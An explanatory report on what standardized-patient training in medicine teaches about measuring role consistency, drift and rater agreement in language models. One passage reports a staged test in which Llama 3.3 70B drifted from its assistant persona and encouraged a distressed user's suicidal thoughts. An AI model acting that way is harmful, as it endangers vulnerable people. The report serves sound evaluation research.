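# What Standardized Patient Training Teaches About Evaluating Role Consistency in Language Models

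## Standardized patients and roles played by language models

A standardized patient (SP) is a person trained to play a particular patient the same way for every student or clinician. Medical schools hire SPs for teaching and examinations, often train several for one case, and check whether they all present it alike. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also play roles. A company can instruct a model to answer as a patient, a customer or a tutor. Without such instructions, a model still answers as the character its developer trained it to play, a helpful assistant. Models sometimes fall out of these roles, and researchers who want to measure how often this happens face a problem that medical educators have worked on since the 1960s, with useful but imperfect results.

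### From the programmed patient to the licensing exam

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California (USC), introduced the first standardized patient (SP) in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea partly to a neurology board examination for which Barrows managed the patients. One patient told him about getting even with a hostile examinee by moving an abnormal foot reflex from one side to the other. Later, while filming the neurological examination with an artist's model, Barrows realized that she too could learn to present a neurological disease and help assess the students.

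The model, Rose McWilliams, became "Patty Dugger", a woman with multiple sclerosis whom Barrows based on a patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. McWilliams learned to simulate paralysed legs, abnormal reflexes in both feet, a selective loss of sensation, blindness in one eye and the real patient's anxiety. Barrows also gave her a checklist for recording what happened with each student. He and Stephen Abrahamson, who directed USC's research on medical education, published the method in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Many colleagues disliked it. One comment on the debut was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and the USC dean received complaints from schools all over the country. Hosts who invited Barrows to speak on neurology often asked him not to mention simulated patients.

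The method became respectable through its use in examinations. In the traditional clinical exam, two examiners observed or questioned a student on a few real patients, so the result depended heavily on which patients and examiners the student got. In 1975 a group of medical teachers in Dundee and Glasgow published an alternative, now known as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Their students rotated through sixteen stations at five minutes each, and at some stations an examiner filled in a checklist that the panel had agreed on beforehand. For history-taking, they suggested that a doctor the students did not know play the patient from a brief of a few lines: a 23-year-old nurse, asthma since childhood, 10 to 15 cigarettes a day, no chest pain. At the next station, the students marked statements about her age, smoking and symptoms as true or false. If the doctor had muddled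 the brief, students would have lost marks for correctly reporting what they had heard.

Schools could not give every student the same test with real patients. *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) points out that different students met different patients, who had to endure one work-up after another. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) adds that a patient's signs may change or the illness may get worse between exams. With SPs, a school could repeat a case all day, or train several people for it and run it at several sites at once. By 1998, about 95 percent of US medical schools taught with SPs, according to SIU School of Medicine's *Model Patients, Model Medical School*.

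By then the method had also reached licensing. *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions* (Boulet, Smee and colleagues, 2009) reports that Canada added an SP examination for its doctors in 1992, the United States required one for foreign graduates from 1998, and the main US licensing sequence included one for domestic graduates too from 2004. That last examination produced more than 1.4 million encounters between candidates and SPs in about its first four years. At that scale, and with careers at stake, differences between performers give candidates unequal chances. The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) gives this reason for strict repeatability in high-stakes tests, where each learner should have "a fair and equal chance". It allows SPs more freedom to respond to individual learners in ordinary teaching.

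A small departure from the case can spoil a test. I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education* (2018) describes an SP playing a woman in her fifties with new diabetes who had been widowed for two years and was just starting to date again. The SP improvised with one student, adding that the woman was seeing someone much younger and having the time of her life. An alert student might reasonably then ask about her sexual history, and this student never got to demonstrate any knowledge of diabetes.

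### Playing the case and recording the student

With Patty Dugger's checklist, McWilliams had to record what the student did as well as play the patient. Cleland and colleagues call this a "dual task", since the SP must stay in role while memorizing the student's behaviour. Examining bodies have divided this work in different ways. In the Canadian exam, as Boulet and colleagues describe it, physicians sat in the room and scored. In the US exam, SPs scored everything except the candidates' written notes. Vu and Barrows describe an arrangement in between, in which SPs fill in a checklist without evaluating the student, and the faculty's scoring rules convert the checklist into a mark.

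An SP can portray the patient correctly but record the encounter wrongly, or the reverse. Suppose the SP is playing a patient with chest pain whose father died of a heart attack. Under the case blueprint (the document that fixes the facts, emotions, physical signs and disclosure rules of a role), the SP should mention the father only when the student asks about illness in the family. If the student asks and the SP answers that both parents are well, the portrayal is wrong. If the SP answers correctly but forgets to tick "asked about family history" afterwards, the record is wrong. Either mistake can lower the student's mark, so the final mark alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred. The SP needs more rehearsal of the role to correct the first mistake and more practice with the checklist to correct the second.

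In evaluations of language models, one model usually plays the role and another, the LLM judge, scores the conversation. This avoids the difficulty of doing both at once, but a low score can still come from a bad performance or bad judging.

### How a language model comes to hold a role

Developers first train a model to predict the next words of an enormous amount of text. To do that well, the model has to predict what very different people and fictional characters would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the trained model to an author who can write many characters. In this usage, a persona is the character a model presents in its output.

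The quickest way to give a language model a persona is with a prompt. Text at the start of the conversation, such as "you are a 58-year-old man with chest pain," changes how probable different continuations are without permanently changing the model. Developers made rudimentary assistants this way, for example by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

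Training can fix a persona more durably. During post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters on many dialogues until it is likely to give the preferred kind of reply without a reminder. This produces the assistant character, the persona that appears by default. Marks and colleagues insist that this character is distinct from the underlying model, as a character is from its author, though they are unsure how completely this picture accounts for an AI assistant's behaviour. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already proposed describing chatbots in terms of role play, which lets people use everyday psychological terms without crediting a chatbot with human characteristics it lacks.

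In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), characters trained into a model withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a prompt alone. The researchers described each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a nonchalant and a malicious one, in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions with those statements in its prompt, and the researchers trained three smaller models to prefer such answers to their own. They then trained the smaller models further on self-descriptions and on conversations that each model had generated with itself in character. These models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the advantage in today's largest systems is an open question.

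Both routes often operate at once, and a model that plays a patient has an assistant character underneath. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, noticed that models prompted to be a lawyer or a researcher typically took on the job but still identified themselves as an AI. An SP who drops the role becomes an employee who knows the case and the purpose of the exam, while a model is likely to fall back on a character trained to be forthcoming and useful, which is close to the opposite of a patient who waits for the right question.

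### Where losing the role matters

Teaching is the use closest to medicine's standardized patients. A model-played patient is a language model prompted or specially trained to act as a patient, and it is much cheaper than a person. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) brings sixteen such simulators for mental health into one framework. Most use prompts built on a written profile, and the paper identifies only one that relies on training the model itself. Counsellors practise on these simulators, and developers use them to test support chatbots without putting distressed people at risk. *EmoPatient* (2026) cites randomized studies in which practice with model-played patients improved clinical decision-making. But *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) lists shifting personas and invented clinical details among the threats to valid training. A student who follows up an invented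 symptom is in the same position as the student who met the widow with the new romance.

Language models also play users, a less familiar role. To test a customer-service agent (a model that can look up and change records as well as talk), researchers have a second model play the customer. τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, instructs the simulated customer to reveal information gradually and not to make things up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that any bias in that customer carries over into the leaderboards built on the test.

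Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how much an agent's score depends on the model playing the user. They kept one agent fixed, let seven different models play the user across 375 tasks, and had an LLM judge score each user against its own instructions. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, a spread of 15.2 points. One weak simulator accounts for half of that spread, but the agent's scores with the other six still differ by up to 7.6 points, enough to reorder a close ranking. In 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user had broken its instructions. The most common fault was volunteering information that the role should reveal only when asked. One user, for example, opened with a name and a phone number. Such slips barely changed the agent's score, so the score alone would not reveal them. In successful conversations, however, the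 agent made about one fewer tool call on average, because the user had done part of its work.

The judge also missed some faults. According to the logs, the simulated user skipped a required action in 54 telecom conversations, and in 20 of them the judge passed a criterion directly related to that action. The count of broken instructions is therefore an estimate, and it is probably too low for faults of this kind.

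The third role is the assistant character itself, and failures in this role can directly affect people outside any exercise or benchmark. Lu and colleagues staged a conversation between a simulated user in emotional distress and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model's internal activity moved steadily away from the pattern typical of its assistant character, and by the end the model was encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the persona their developers intend.

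### Accuracy, consistency, realism and drift

People use "staying in character" to mean several different things, which we can distinguish using the example of the chest-pain patient. Suppose the blueprint fixes five features: the pain began two hours ago, it spreads to the left arm, the patient smokes, the patient is frightened, and the patient's father died of a heart attack, which the patient reveals only if asked.

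Portrayal accuracy is the share of specified features that the performer presents correctly. Vu and Barrows define it this way for SPs and include the patient's emotional state along with the history and physical signs. A performer who gets everything right except the detail about the father scores four out of five features, or 80 percent.

Portrayal consistency is how far the portrayal stays the same, whether or not it is accurate. It can fail within one conversation, when a patient contradicts an earlier answer, or across conversations. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* (Yauger, Konopasky and Battista, 2020) reports two terms for consistency across conversations: reproducibility, when one SP performs alike with every student, and replicability, when several SPs perform one scenario alike. Papers on language models use terms more loosely. Sabour and colleagues, for example,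 use "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the written profile, which this report calls accuracy.

A performer can be consistent and wrong. If an SP tells all ten students in a session that the father died in a car crash but gets the other four features right, accuracy is 80 percent every time and consistency is perfect. Comparing the students is fair because they all faced the same test, but the test no longer shows who can recognize a family history of heart disease. A second SP might present all five features correctly to five students and only three of them to the other five. The average accuracy is again 80 percent, but half the students met a harder or misleading version of the patient. Averages can hide even more when a feature is a number. If the blueprint puts the pain at 6 out of 10, and the SP says 4 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, the mean is correct even though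 every student heard a wrong number.

Realism is how closely the portrayal resembles a real patient. A model that recites the blueprint in neat sentences may be accurate and consistent but not sound like someone in pain. A portrayal can also be realistic but inaccurate. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) warns that a more natural conversation can still be invalid if the simulated user supplies information that the original user never gave. Human SPs are themselves an imperfect standard for realism. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares model-played patients with human SPs and treats the SPs' dialogue as only a realistic proxy for that of real patients.

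Drift is a change over time that the role description does not call for. A portrayal drifts when the chest-pain patient's fear fades over the afternoon because the SP is bored, or when a model playing the patient starts by describing the pain and twenty turns later recommends an electrocardiogram. It is not drift if the patient grows calmer because the student has explained what will happen next, provided the blueprint allows for that. Raters also drift when they gradually become stricter or more lenient about the same behaviour.

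Medical educators have checks for all of these faults, from rehearsal against a blueprint to second raters and retraining. Some of these checks may not measure the same thing in a model, because the same procedure can produce results with different causes. An SP on the twentieth student of the day may be tired. A model with no memory between conversations starts the twentieth exactly as it started the first, but by the twentieth turn of a single conversation, its prompt includes everything already written, including its own mistakes.

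## Writing the role and rehearsing it

Preparation starts with the case blueprint, the written standard educators need to check whether SPs are playing a case correctly. Educators usually base it on a real patient. Then they recruit people to play the role, rehearse with them, try the case out on a stand-in student and decide whether each performer is ready. Someone who wants a language model to play a patient can follow the same steps, but many people just write a one-sentence prompt and start the conversation.

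### From a real patient to a case blueprint

ASPE published standards of best practice in 2017. They reflect a consensus among experienced educators about good practice and don't measure how much each step contributes. ASPE tells educators to start from an authentic problem and from learning objectives they can assess, to involve experts on the subject, and to leave time for review and for corrections after a trial run. The finished case should cover the patient's situation and backstory, medical history, manner, and signs and symptoms. It should also include the students' instructions and the scoring forms.

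A real patient's file contains much more than a performer can use, so a physician has to pick out the features that matter. The University of Manitoba did this for an examination of 98 final-year medical students in 1988. For each case, the faculty member in charge listed the essential clinical features of a real patient. The case's blueprint combined this list with the scoring rules, the pass mark and the remedial work for students who failed. Trainers taught the SPs from the list, and raters later checked the SPs' accuracy against it. The lists for the sixteen cases the raters checked had between 8 and 31 features each. Of the 330 features in total, 290 concerned the patient's history, 27 were physical findings and only 13 were emotional.

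The medical file is an imperfect source even for the facts. In 1982, ten residents worked through four cases twice, once with the real patient and once with an SP, and obtained different numbers of critical findings from the two. The difference came mainly from one case, in which the real patient failed to recall some of what was in the medical record used to make the scoring key. A blueprint therefore has to specify what the patient remembers as well as what is true.

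Software can now do some of the abstracting. *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients in Clinical Communication* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-played patient that splits a case report into sections, such as chief complaint and family history, and then into the smallest separate facts. One dental case yields "Pain in the right posterior tooth and facial swelling for 4 d," which suits a blueprint. But it also yields the X-ray findings, the diagnosis and the drug doses, none of which the patient should know on arrival. A human trainer would leave these out or mark them as unknown to the patient, whereas this system needs another component to keep the patient from sounding like a dentist.

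### Deciding what the patient volunteers

A list of facts doesn't determine when the patient should mention them. Manitoba's training protocol left this open, and SPs playing the same patient made different choices. In one 1988 case, one SP volunteered 29 percent of the features that came up and the other 18 percent. The previous year, SPs in three of fifteen cases had differed by 9 to 17 percentage points. Raters couldn't count these differences as errors because the SPs hadn't broken any rule. Still, a student who met the more talkative SP had to think of fewer questions.

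To prevent this, the case writer can sort the facts by how readily the patient reveals them. The patient offers some in the first sentence, gives others in reply to an open question such as "tell me about the pain," and reveals the rest only when the student asks specifically. The writer also has to decide which questions are specific enough. If the student asks "Is everyone at home well?", should the patient mention the father's heart attack? Two careful SPs could respond differently, and so could two runs of the same model.

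Giving a model a rule doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. The simulated customers in *UserProxyBench* had instructions about what to hold back, but their most common fault was still disclosing information without being asked.

### Turning a vague prompt into a blueprint

Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to prompt design*, show how much a short prompt leaves open. They asked three chatbots for an SP script about a 30-year-old man who had had a headache for four hours. ChatGPT's patient had a dull ache, mostly on the right side. Gemini's had a throbbing pain in the center of the forehead, and Claude's had a throbbing pain above and behind the right eye, rated 7 out of 10. All three scripts fit the prompt, but each would have given a student a different headache to assess. These models are old, and they were writing scripts instead of playing the patient. A better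 model still wouldn't solve this problem, because the prompt doesn't say where the pain is.

The chest-pain patient from the previous section can serve as an example of the repair. Suppose a teacher starts with this prompt: "You are a 58-year-old man with chest pain. Answer the student's questions." A usable blueprint might look like this (the details are invented for illustration):

| Part of the blueprint | Instructions to the performer |
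|---|---|
| Opening | Say that you have had a pain in your chest for two hours. Then wait for a question. |
| Facts | The pain is a pressure behind the breastbone, 6 out of 10 throughout. It spreads to your left arm. You have never had it before. You smoke 15 cigarettes a day and take no medicines. Your father died of a heart attack at 61. |
| Affect | You are frightened and give short answers. You become calmer only if the student explains what will happen next. |
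| Disclosure rules | Describe the pressure if the student asks about the pain in general. Mention your arm only if the student asks whether the pain spreads or whether anything else hurts. Mention smoking only if asked about smoking or habits, and your father only if asked about illness in the family or about your parents. If the student asks "Anything else?", say no. |
| Knowledge | You don't know what is causing the pain. Don't use medical terms or suggest tests. |
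| Questions the script does not cover | If the student asks about a symptom, illness or medicine that isn't listed, say "Not that I've noticed." If the question is about everyday life, give a short answer with no bearing on your health and keep to it. Don't agree with a suggestion just because the student makes it. |

The last row needs the most medical judgment. The default reply, "Not that I've noticed," amounts to a no, which is also clinical information. If the student asks about sweating, which often accompanies a heart attack, that reply could lead the student away from the right diagnosis. "I don't know" would be more neutral, but it would sound strange because a patient can usually tell whether he is sweating. The physician should therefore include answers to the likely questions (sweating, nausea, shortness of breath) in the facts and leave the default reply for questions nobody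 expected.

Maaz and colleagues also recommend specifying the emotions and tone of the patient's replies, and having a person review whatever the model produces.

### Choosing who plays the role

Case documents usually specify the age and body type a recruiter should look for. ASPE also expects educators to screen SPs for conflicts of interest and for roles that could harm them, and to let SPs turn a role down. For example, someone whose own father has just died of a heart attack may not want to spend a day answering questions about it.

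Three graduate students, two in nursing and one in social work, watched 383 taped encounters from the Manitoba examination and compared each SP's answers with the list of essential features. They gave the SP the benefit of the doubt when an answer was ambiguous. Accuracy averaged 93.4 percent. It was about 94 percent for history, 90 percent for emotion and only 79 percent for physical findings.

SPs with acting or role-playing experience presented physical findings with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for those without it, but they were no more accurate in presenting history or emotion. The gap in physical findings is weak evidence, since only five cases included such findings and acting experience explained about 2 percent of the variation in those scores. Earlier work as an SP was associated with better portrayal of emotion (94 versus 82 percent) and, less clearly, of physical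 findings (83 versus 75 percent). SPs who reported understanding the patient's problem well scored 95 percent overall, compared with 90 percent for those who reported a fair understanding. SPs over 60 did as well as the others or better, although educators had suspected that older people would be less accurate.

Recruitment may have mattered more than training. The SPs who worked only in the 1987 examination averaged 85.7 percent, and those who worked only in 1988 averaged 93.8 percent. The same trainer prepared both groups. If the training had improved, the thirteen SPs who worked in both years should have improved too, but their average fell from 94.6 to 92.5 percent. This suggests that the trainer had become better at picking people. The returning SPs were already very accurate, though, so they had little room to improve, even with better training.

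With models, the equivalent decision is which one to use. Qu and colleagues ran their system on three models and had physicians rate the dental conversations without knowing which model produced them. The GPT-4o version stayed closest to the case report on a measure of text similarity, but the physicians gave it the lowest scores for accuracy (94.9 percent) and role-playing. Its answers were plain and sometimes ignored the patient's personality. The differences are small and come from a handful of dental cases, but they suggest that a developer should try several models on the actual case before choosing one.

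### Rehearsing with people

In Switzerland, the clinical part of the medical licensing exam runs at five sites at the same time, in French and German, so several groups of SPs have to play each patient in the same way. *Simulated patients' role-portrayal* (Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers prepare them. During five days of national meetings, participants agree on how to interpret and perform the scripts, including how a patient in pain should react, and film a model performance of every scenario. Trainers at each site then use the videos with their own SPs in two sessions of two hours each, spaced apart. During the exam, trainers watch some of the encounters through one-way mirrors or a video feed.

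Most of the effort goes into making the sites consistent with one another. If each trainer had a different idea of severe pain, more local rehearsal would only make the SPs more consistent within each site. A film also standardizes details that are hard to put into words, such as how long a frightened man hesitates before he answers. The SPs did very well in later audits, but no comparison group had less preparation, so we can't tell from this exam whether five days were necessary.

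Manitoba's SPs received different amounts of training, which allows a rough comparison. Nine SPs with one session averaged 88.3 percent accuracy, eighteen with two sessions averaged 95.2 percent, and five with three sessions averaged 91.7 percent. By total hours, accuracy was highest, at 96 percent, among SPs with three hours of training. Those with one or two hours scored between 90 and 91 percent. The five SPs with three sessions were also the only ones with four hours.

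The study was observational, and trainers probably added sessions when an SP was struggling or the case was hard, so lower accuracy after three sessions doesn't show that the third did harm. For physical findings, accuracy was 93 percent after two sessions and 49 percent after three, and extra practice is very unlikely to have caused that drop. The comparison between one session and two has the same problem, since the SPs also played different cases. Two sessions and about three hours is a reasonable starting point, but the study can't show that this amount of training produced the accuracy.

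The figures on physicians' help are even less consistent. SPs portrayed emotion with 77 percent accuracy if no physician had attended their training, and with 97 percent if one had attended a single session. Attendance made no difference to how accurately they gave the history. Accuracy on physical findings was 90 percent with a physician at one session, 73 percent with a physician at two, and 100 percent with a physician at three. Every SP who had to present physical findings had a physician at some point, so there is no comparison group without one. These figures are poor evidence for having a physician at training, though it makes sense to include someone who knows what a weak leg looks like.

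### Deciding that a performer is ready

ASPE expects trainers to give SPs repeated practice and targeted feedback until they are ready, and to fix any problems found in a trial run before using the case. A trainer's general impression isn't a good substitute. At Manitoba, the trainer rated how well each SP would perform. The ratings were somewhat related to accuracy in the history, but SPs rated above 75 percent portrayed emotion less accurately (80 percent) than those with lower ratings (94 percent). The SPs' own confidence was hardly a better predictor. One likely reason is that the training included no full rehearsal with an independent clinician in the student's place, so the trainer had never seen the SPs do what the exam would require.

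A developer can easily make the same mistake with a model by asking a few friendly questions, getting fluent answers and declaring the patient ready. A proper trial run would include a student who jumps between topics, asks leading questions and asks about things that aren't in the blueprint. The developer can repeat this trial twenty times with little effort, which no trainer could reasonably ask of an SP.

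### Rehearsing with a model

A standardized patient who makes a mistake in rehearsal can remember the correction. If a model has no memory between conversations, the developer has to make the correction last by putting it into the prompt, into other software that checks the replies, or into the model's parameters through fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behavior).

The simplest method is to add worked dialogues to the prompt. Maaz and colleagues suggest giving the model one or more finished scripts before asking for a new one, which is a little like showing SPs the model video. The examples convey tone and length better than a description would. They can also introduce unwanted content, such as a symptom from the old case appearing in the new one, so the developer has to check for that too.

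#### Adding a checker

Qu and colleagues divided the patient's role among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first turns the teacher's requirements, such as age, personality and communication barriers, into a character with rules of behavior. The second finds the relevant facts in the case report. The third assesses the student's question and selects instructions for how to respond, and the fourth writes the reply. Before the reply enters the conversation, the fifth checks whether it repeats the student's question, shows more knowledge than a patient would have, or breaks a disclosure rule by giving away too much at once.

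The researchers compared this system with a single model, Qwen3-32B, given the same case report and teacher's requirements. Physicians judged 1.28 percent of the five-agent system's replies to be misleading, meaning medically inaccurate and based on something outside the case report, compared with 4.72 percent of the single model's. The five-agent system was no more accurate on the case itself, scoring 96.2 percent to the single model's 97.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show which agent reduced the misleading replies, which might be the checker or the agent that passes on only the relevant facts.

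Most of the test questions were clear and competent because GPT-4 wrote them after seeing dialogues by experienced teachers. Real students' questions are often clumsier. In a smaller test with deliberately bad questions, the system recognized excessive jargon fairly well but did notably worse with leading questions, to which it tended to overreact. This weakness matters because the simulated patient is meant for beginners, who ask a lot of leading questions.

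The physicians' ratings may also reward added details that could mislead students. When a student asked about bleeding gums, the single model replied that it was just a little blood. The five-agent patient running on DeepSeek-V3 added a fear that the blood might one day stop clotting. The physicians gave this version full marks for teaching usefulness, and it does sound more like a worried person. But a good student might respond by asking about bleeding disorders and have less time for the rest of the history. If the case calls for that fear, it should be in the blueprint so that every performer knows to include it.

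#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to ordinary rehearsal because it changes the model that plays the role. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three open models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions so that the models could play the real participants in simulated meetings. For comparison, they gave the untuned models a prompt with a description of the speaker, sample remarks and statistics such as how often the speaker asked questions.

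To measure whether the models stayed in role, the researchers trained a classifier on real transcripts to recognize each speaker. They then counted how often it attributed a model's lines to the right person in the first and last tenth of a meeting. This share changed by an average of 12.8 percentage points without fine-tuning and 8.0 with it. The fine-tuned models drifted less in only 12 of 18 comparisons. The largest gains were in the simulated court, where one untuned model's share fell by 44.8 points during a hearing.

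Some of the fine-tuned models became easier to recognize as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the models' training examples started in the middle of a conversation, so the opening of a meeting was unfamiliar. The models' context was also limited to the last 1,024 tokens of the discussion, well under a thousand words. A model with the whole conversation in its context might drift differently.

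The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. The classifier recognized 23 percent of the untuned models' lines with the full prompt and 9 percent with no prompt. For fine-tuned models, the figures were 39 and 20 percent, so a fine-tuned model with no prompt was almost as recognizable as an untuned model with the full one. Extra material could even lower the score, since the fine-tuned models rose to 51 percent without the sample remarks.

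Surprisingly, the untuned models' score stayed about the same, at 24 percent, when the researchers removed the persona description, sample remarks and statistics all at once. It dropped to 13 percent when they instead removed the list of meeting topics. On this measure at least, the list of topics helped more than the information about the speaker. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the persona material is essential for untuned models.

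The classifier measures whether a line sounds like the right person, which is only part of what a patient role requires. A fine-tuned model could sound like the frightened man with chest pain and still get his father's illness wrong. Fine-tuning also requires many examples, which a newly written case doesn't have unless another model generates them, as in *Open Character Training*. If the physician later changes a fact, the developer has to train the model again, while changing a prompt takes a minute. It seems sensible to use fine-tuning for lasting habits, such as waiting to be asked, and to keep the facts of each case in the prompt. Developers can also reward a model for consistency during training, if they can score it reliably.

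### When the script has no answer

Students will ask about something that isn't in the case, however carefully a physician writes it. ASPE wants trainers to give SPs strategies for such questions, and rehearsal exposes many of the gaps. An SP preparing the chest-pain case might ask, "Is my mother still alive?" The trainer decides that she is, tells everyone who plays the role, and adds the answer to the blueprint. If the question first comes up during the exam, the SP has to improvise, but can give the next student the same answer and tell the trainer at the break.

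A model normally answers without requesting the missing detail. It produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and "She passed away a few years ago" is as fluent as "Yes, she's 84." Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the mother can be dead in one conversation and alive in the next. Within a single conversation, the first answer remains in the text and the model will usually stick to it, so a teacher who reads only one transcript sees a complete and believable family and can easily miss the problem. Turning off the randomness helps only a little, because students word and order their questions differently.

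A checking agent has the same difficulty. It can reject a reply that contradicts the blueprint, but the blueprint contains nothing about the patient's mother, so the agent can't determine which answer the physician would have chosen. If it enforces a rule against adding facts, the patient has to avoid an ordinary question about his own family.

The developer therefore has to look for the gaps that an SP would have pointed out. One way is to take questions that the blueprint doesn't cover, ask the model each one in many fresh conversations, and see which answers change. The physician can then settle the answers that matter and add them to the blueprint. This will miss any gap that the model fills the same way every time. For example, the model may always give the patient high blood pressure because similar patients often have it. To find these gaps, someone has to compare the answers with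 the blueprint line by line.

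## Agreement between raters, human and automatic

Two people who compare the same performance with its blueprint may judge it differently, so educators check how well raters agree before relying on them. Research papers often merge two separate questions about agreement. One is whether observers agree about the portrayal, for example on whether the chest-pain patient seemed frightened. The other is whether SPs agree when they score students, for example on whether a student asked about illness in the family.

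In *Training and Validation of Incognito Standardized Patients for Assessing Oncology Fellows' Performance*, Shirazi, Emami and Yakhforoshha (2021) trained eight standardized patients (SPs) in Tehran to act as cancer patients and score how well trainee oncologists broke bad news. To check the scoring, they compared the SPs' checklists with those of oncologists who had watched the same encounters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.82. Agreement between SPs who played the same patient averaged 0.86.

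Experts rated each SP's portrayal on ten verbal and nonverbal features, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good or excellent). The average was 2.97, but it's hard to tell how much the experts agreed. The abstract gives the reliability of the portrayal as "r = 0.89", but this figure is the percentage of identical item ratings. The methods section describes the check as a comparison of two role-plays by the same SP, while the results table labels it inter-rater reliability. If the ratings come from two role-plays, a difference could mean that the SP performed differently or that the experts disagreed. To measure only the experts' agreement, the researchers would have to show every expert the same recording.

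### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who give one answer most of the time will often agree by luck. Suppose two raters check 200 items of a portrayal and mark each one as correct or incorrect:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: correct** | 165 | 15 | 180 |
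| **Rater A: incorrect** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The raters agree on 170 of the 200 items, or 85 percent. But each of them marks 90 percent of the items as correct. If they had scattered those marks at random, both would have marked an item correct 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and incorrect 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone would therefore produce 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

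kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Kappa is this low because the SP is so accurate. With 90 percent of the features right, there are few errors for the raters to agree on, and chance agreement is high. If both raters had marked half the items incorrect and still agreed on 85 percent, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.70. So a school with excellent SPs can get a lower kappa than a school with poor ones, even if its raters agree just as often.

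The low kappa still matters, because each rater found 20 errors and only five were the same. Either rater's list is enough to estimate the SP's overall accuracy, since both give 90 percent. But a trainer who corrects the SP from rater A's list will spend most of the session on things that rater B thought were fine. Publishing the whole table helps, because neither percentage agreement nor kappa on its own shows how few errors the two lists share.

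Kappa can be zero when raters almost always agree. If one rater ticks an item for all 42 students and the other ticks it for 41, they agree on 98 percent of the students. The agreement expected by chance is also 98 percent, so kappa is 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement you would expect if you pooled all the ratings and paired them at random. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.15 and the expected disagreement is about 0.18, so alpha is also about 0.17. Researchers use alpha mainly because it works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Like weighted kappa, it can also treat a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5.

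For total scores, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between students:

intraclass correlation = student variance / (student variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Suppose one rater gives three students 60, 70 and 80 percent, and another gives them 50, 60 and 70. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1, because the raters put the students in the same order with the same gaps. The intraclass correlation is 0.67, because the second rater is consistently 10 points harsher. In an exam with a fixed pass mark, those 10 points can decide whether a student passes. Some versions of the intraclass correlation ignore such constant differences, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on who is being rated. If the students are about equally good, even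 small disagreements between raters make it low.

### How well SPs agree about students

The Manitoba figures on SPs' accuracy come from Tamblyn's (1989) doctoral thesis, *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*. Its third study tested the SPs as raters. In 1987, Manitoba and Southern Illinois University ran the same examination, each with its own SPs. A few months later, 44 of these SPs watched videotapes of 456 encounters from both universities and scored the students on the case they had played. For most of the 252 items, the SPs marked only whether the student had done something. Since all the raters of a case saw the same tapes, any difference in their scores came from the raters.

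The SPs agreed on 81 percent of the items, and the average kappa was 0.45. Agreement was excellent or perfect for 40 percent of the item comparisons, but slight or poor for 36 percent. Some of the poor values came from the problem with kappa described above, because in about a third of the comparisons at least one rater had ticked the item for every student or for none. When Tamblyn excluded these comparisons, the share with slight or poor agreement fell to 25 percent.

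For total scores, the intraclass correlation was 0.41 between SPs trained at different universities and 0.42 between SPs trained at the same one, so training at the same university evidently didn't improve agreement. (The overall agreement of "r = .41" in the abstract appears to be the first of these intraclass correlations, not an ordinary correlation.) More surprisingly, the SPs' total scores agreed no better with their own earlier scores for the same students, at 0.37.

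That last comparison isn't quite fair, because the SPs scored from memory after playing the patient on the day of the exam, while the second time they had just watched a tape. Manitoba's students averaged 72 percent on the day and 65 percent on tape. Tamblyn suggests that SPs who couldn't remember whether a student had done something tended to give credit for it.

SPs agreed least about communication. In two cases they rated it on a seven-point scale, and agreement rarely exceeded 40 percent until Tamblyn merged the seven points into three. Even then, kappa in one of these cases was below 0.1 between different SPs, but 0.49 between two ratings by the same SP. The SPs seem to have had fairly stable ideas of good communication, but these ideas differed from one SP to another.

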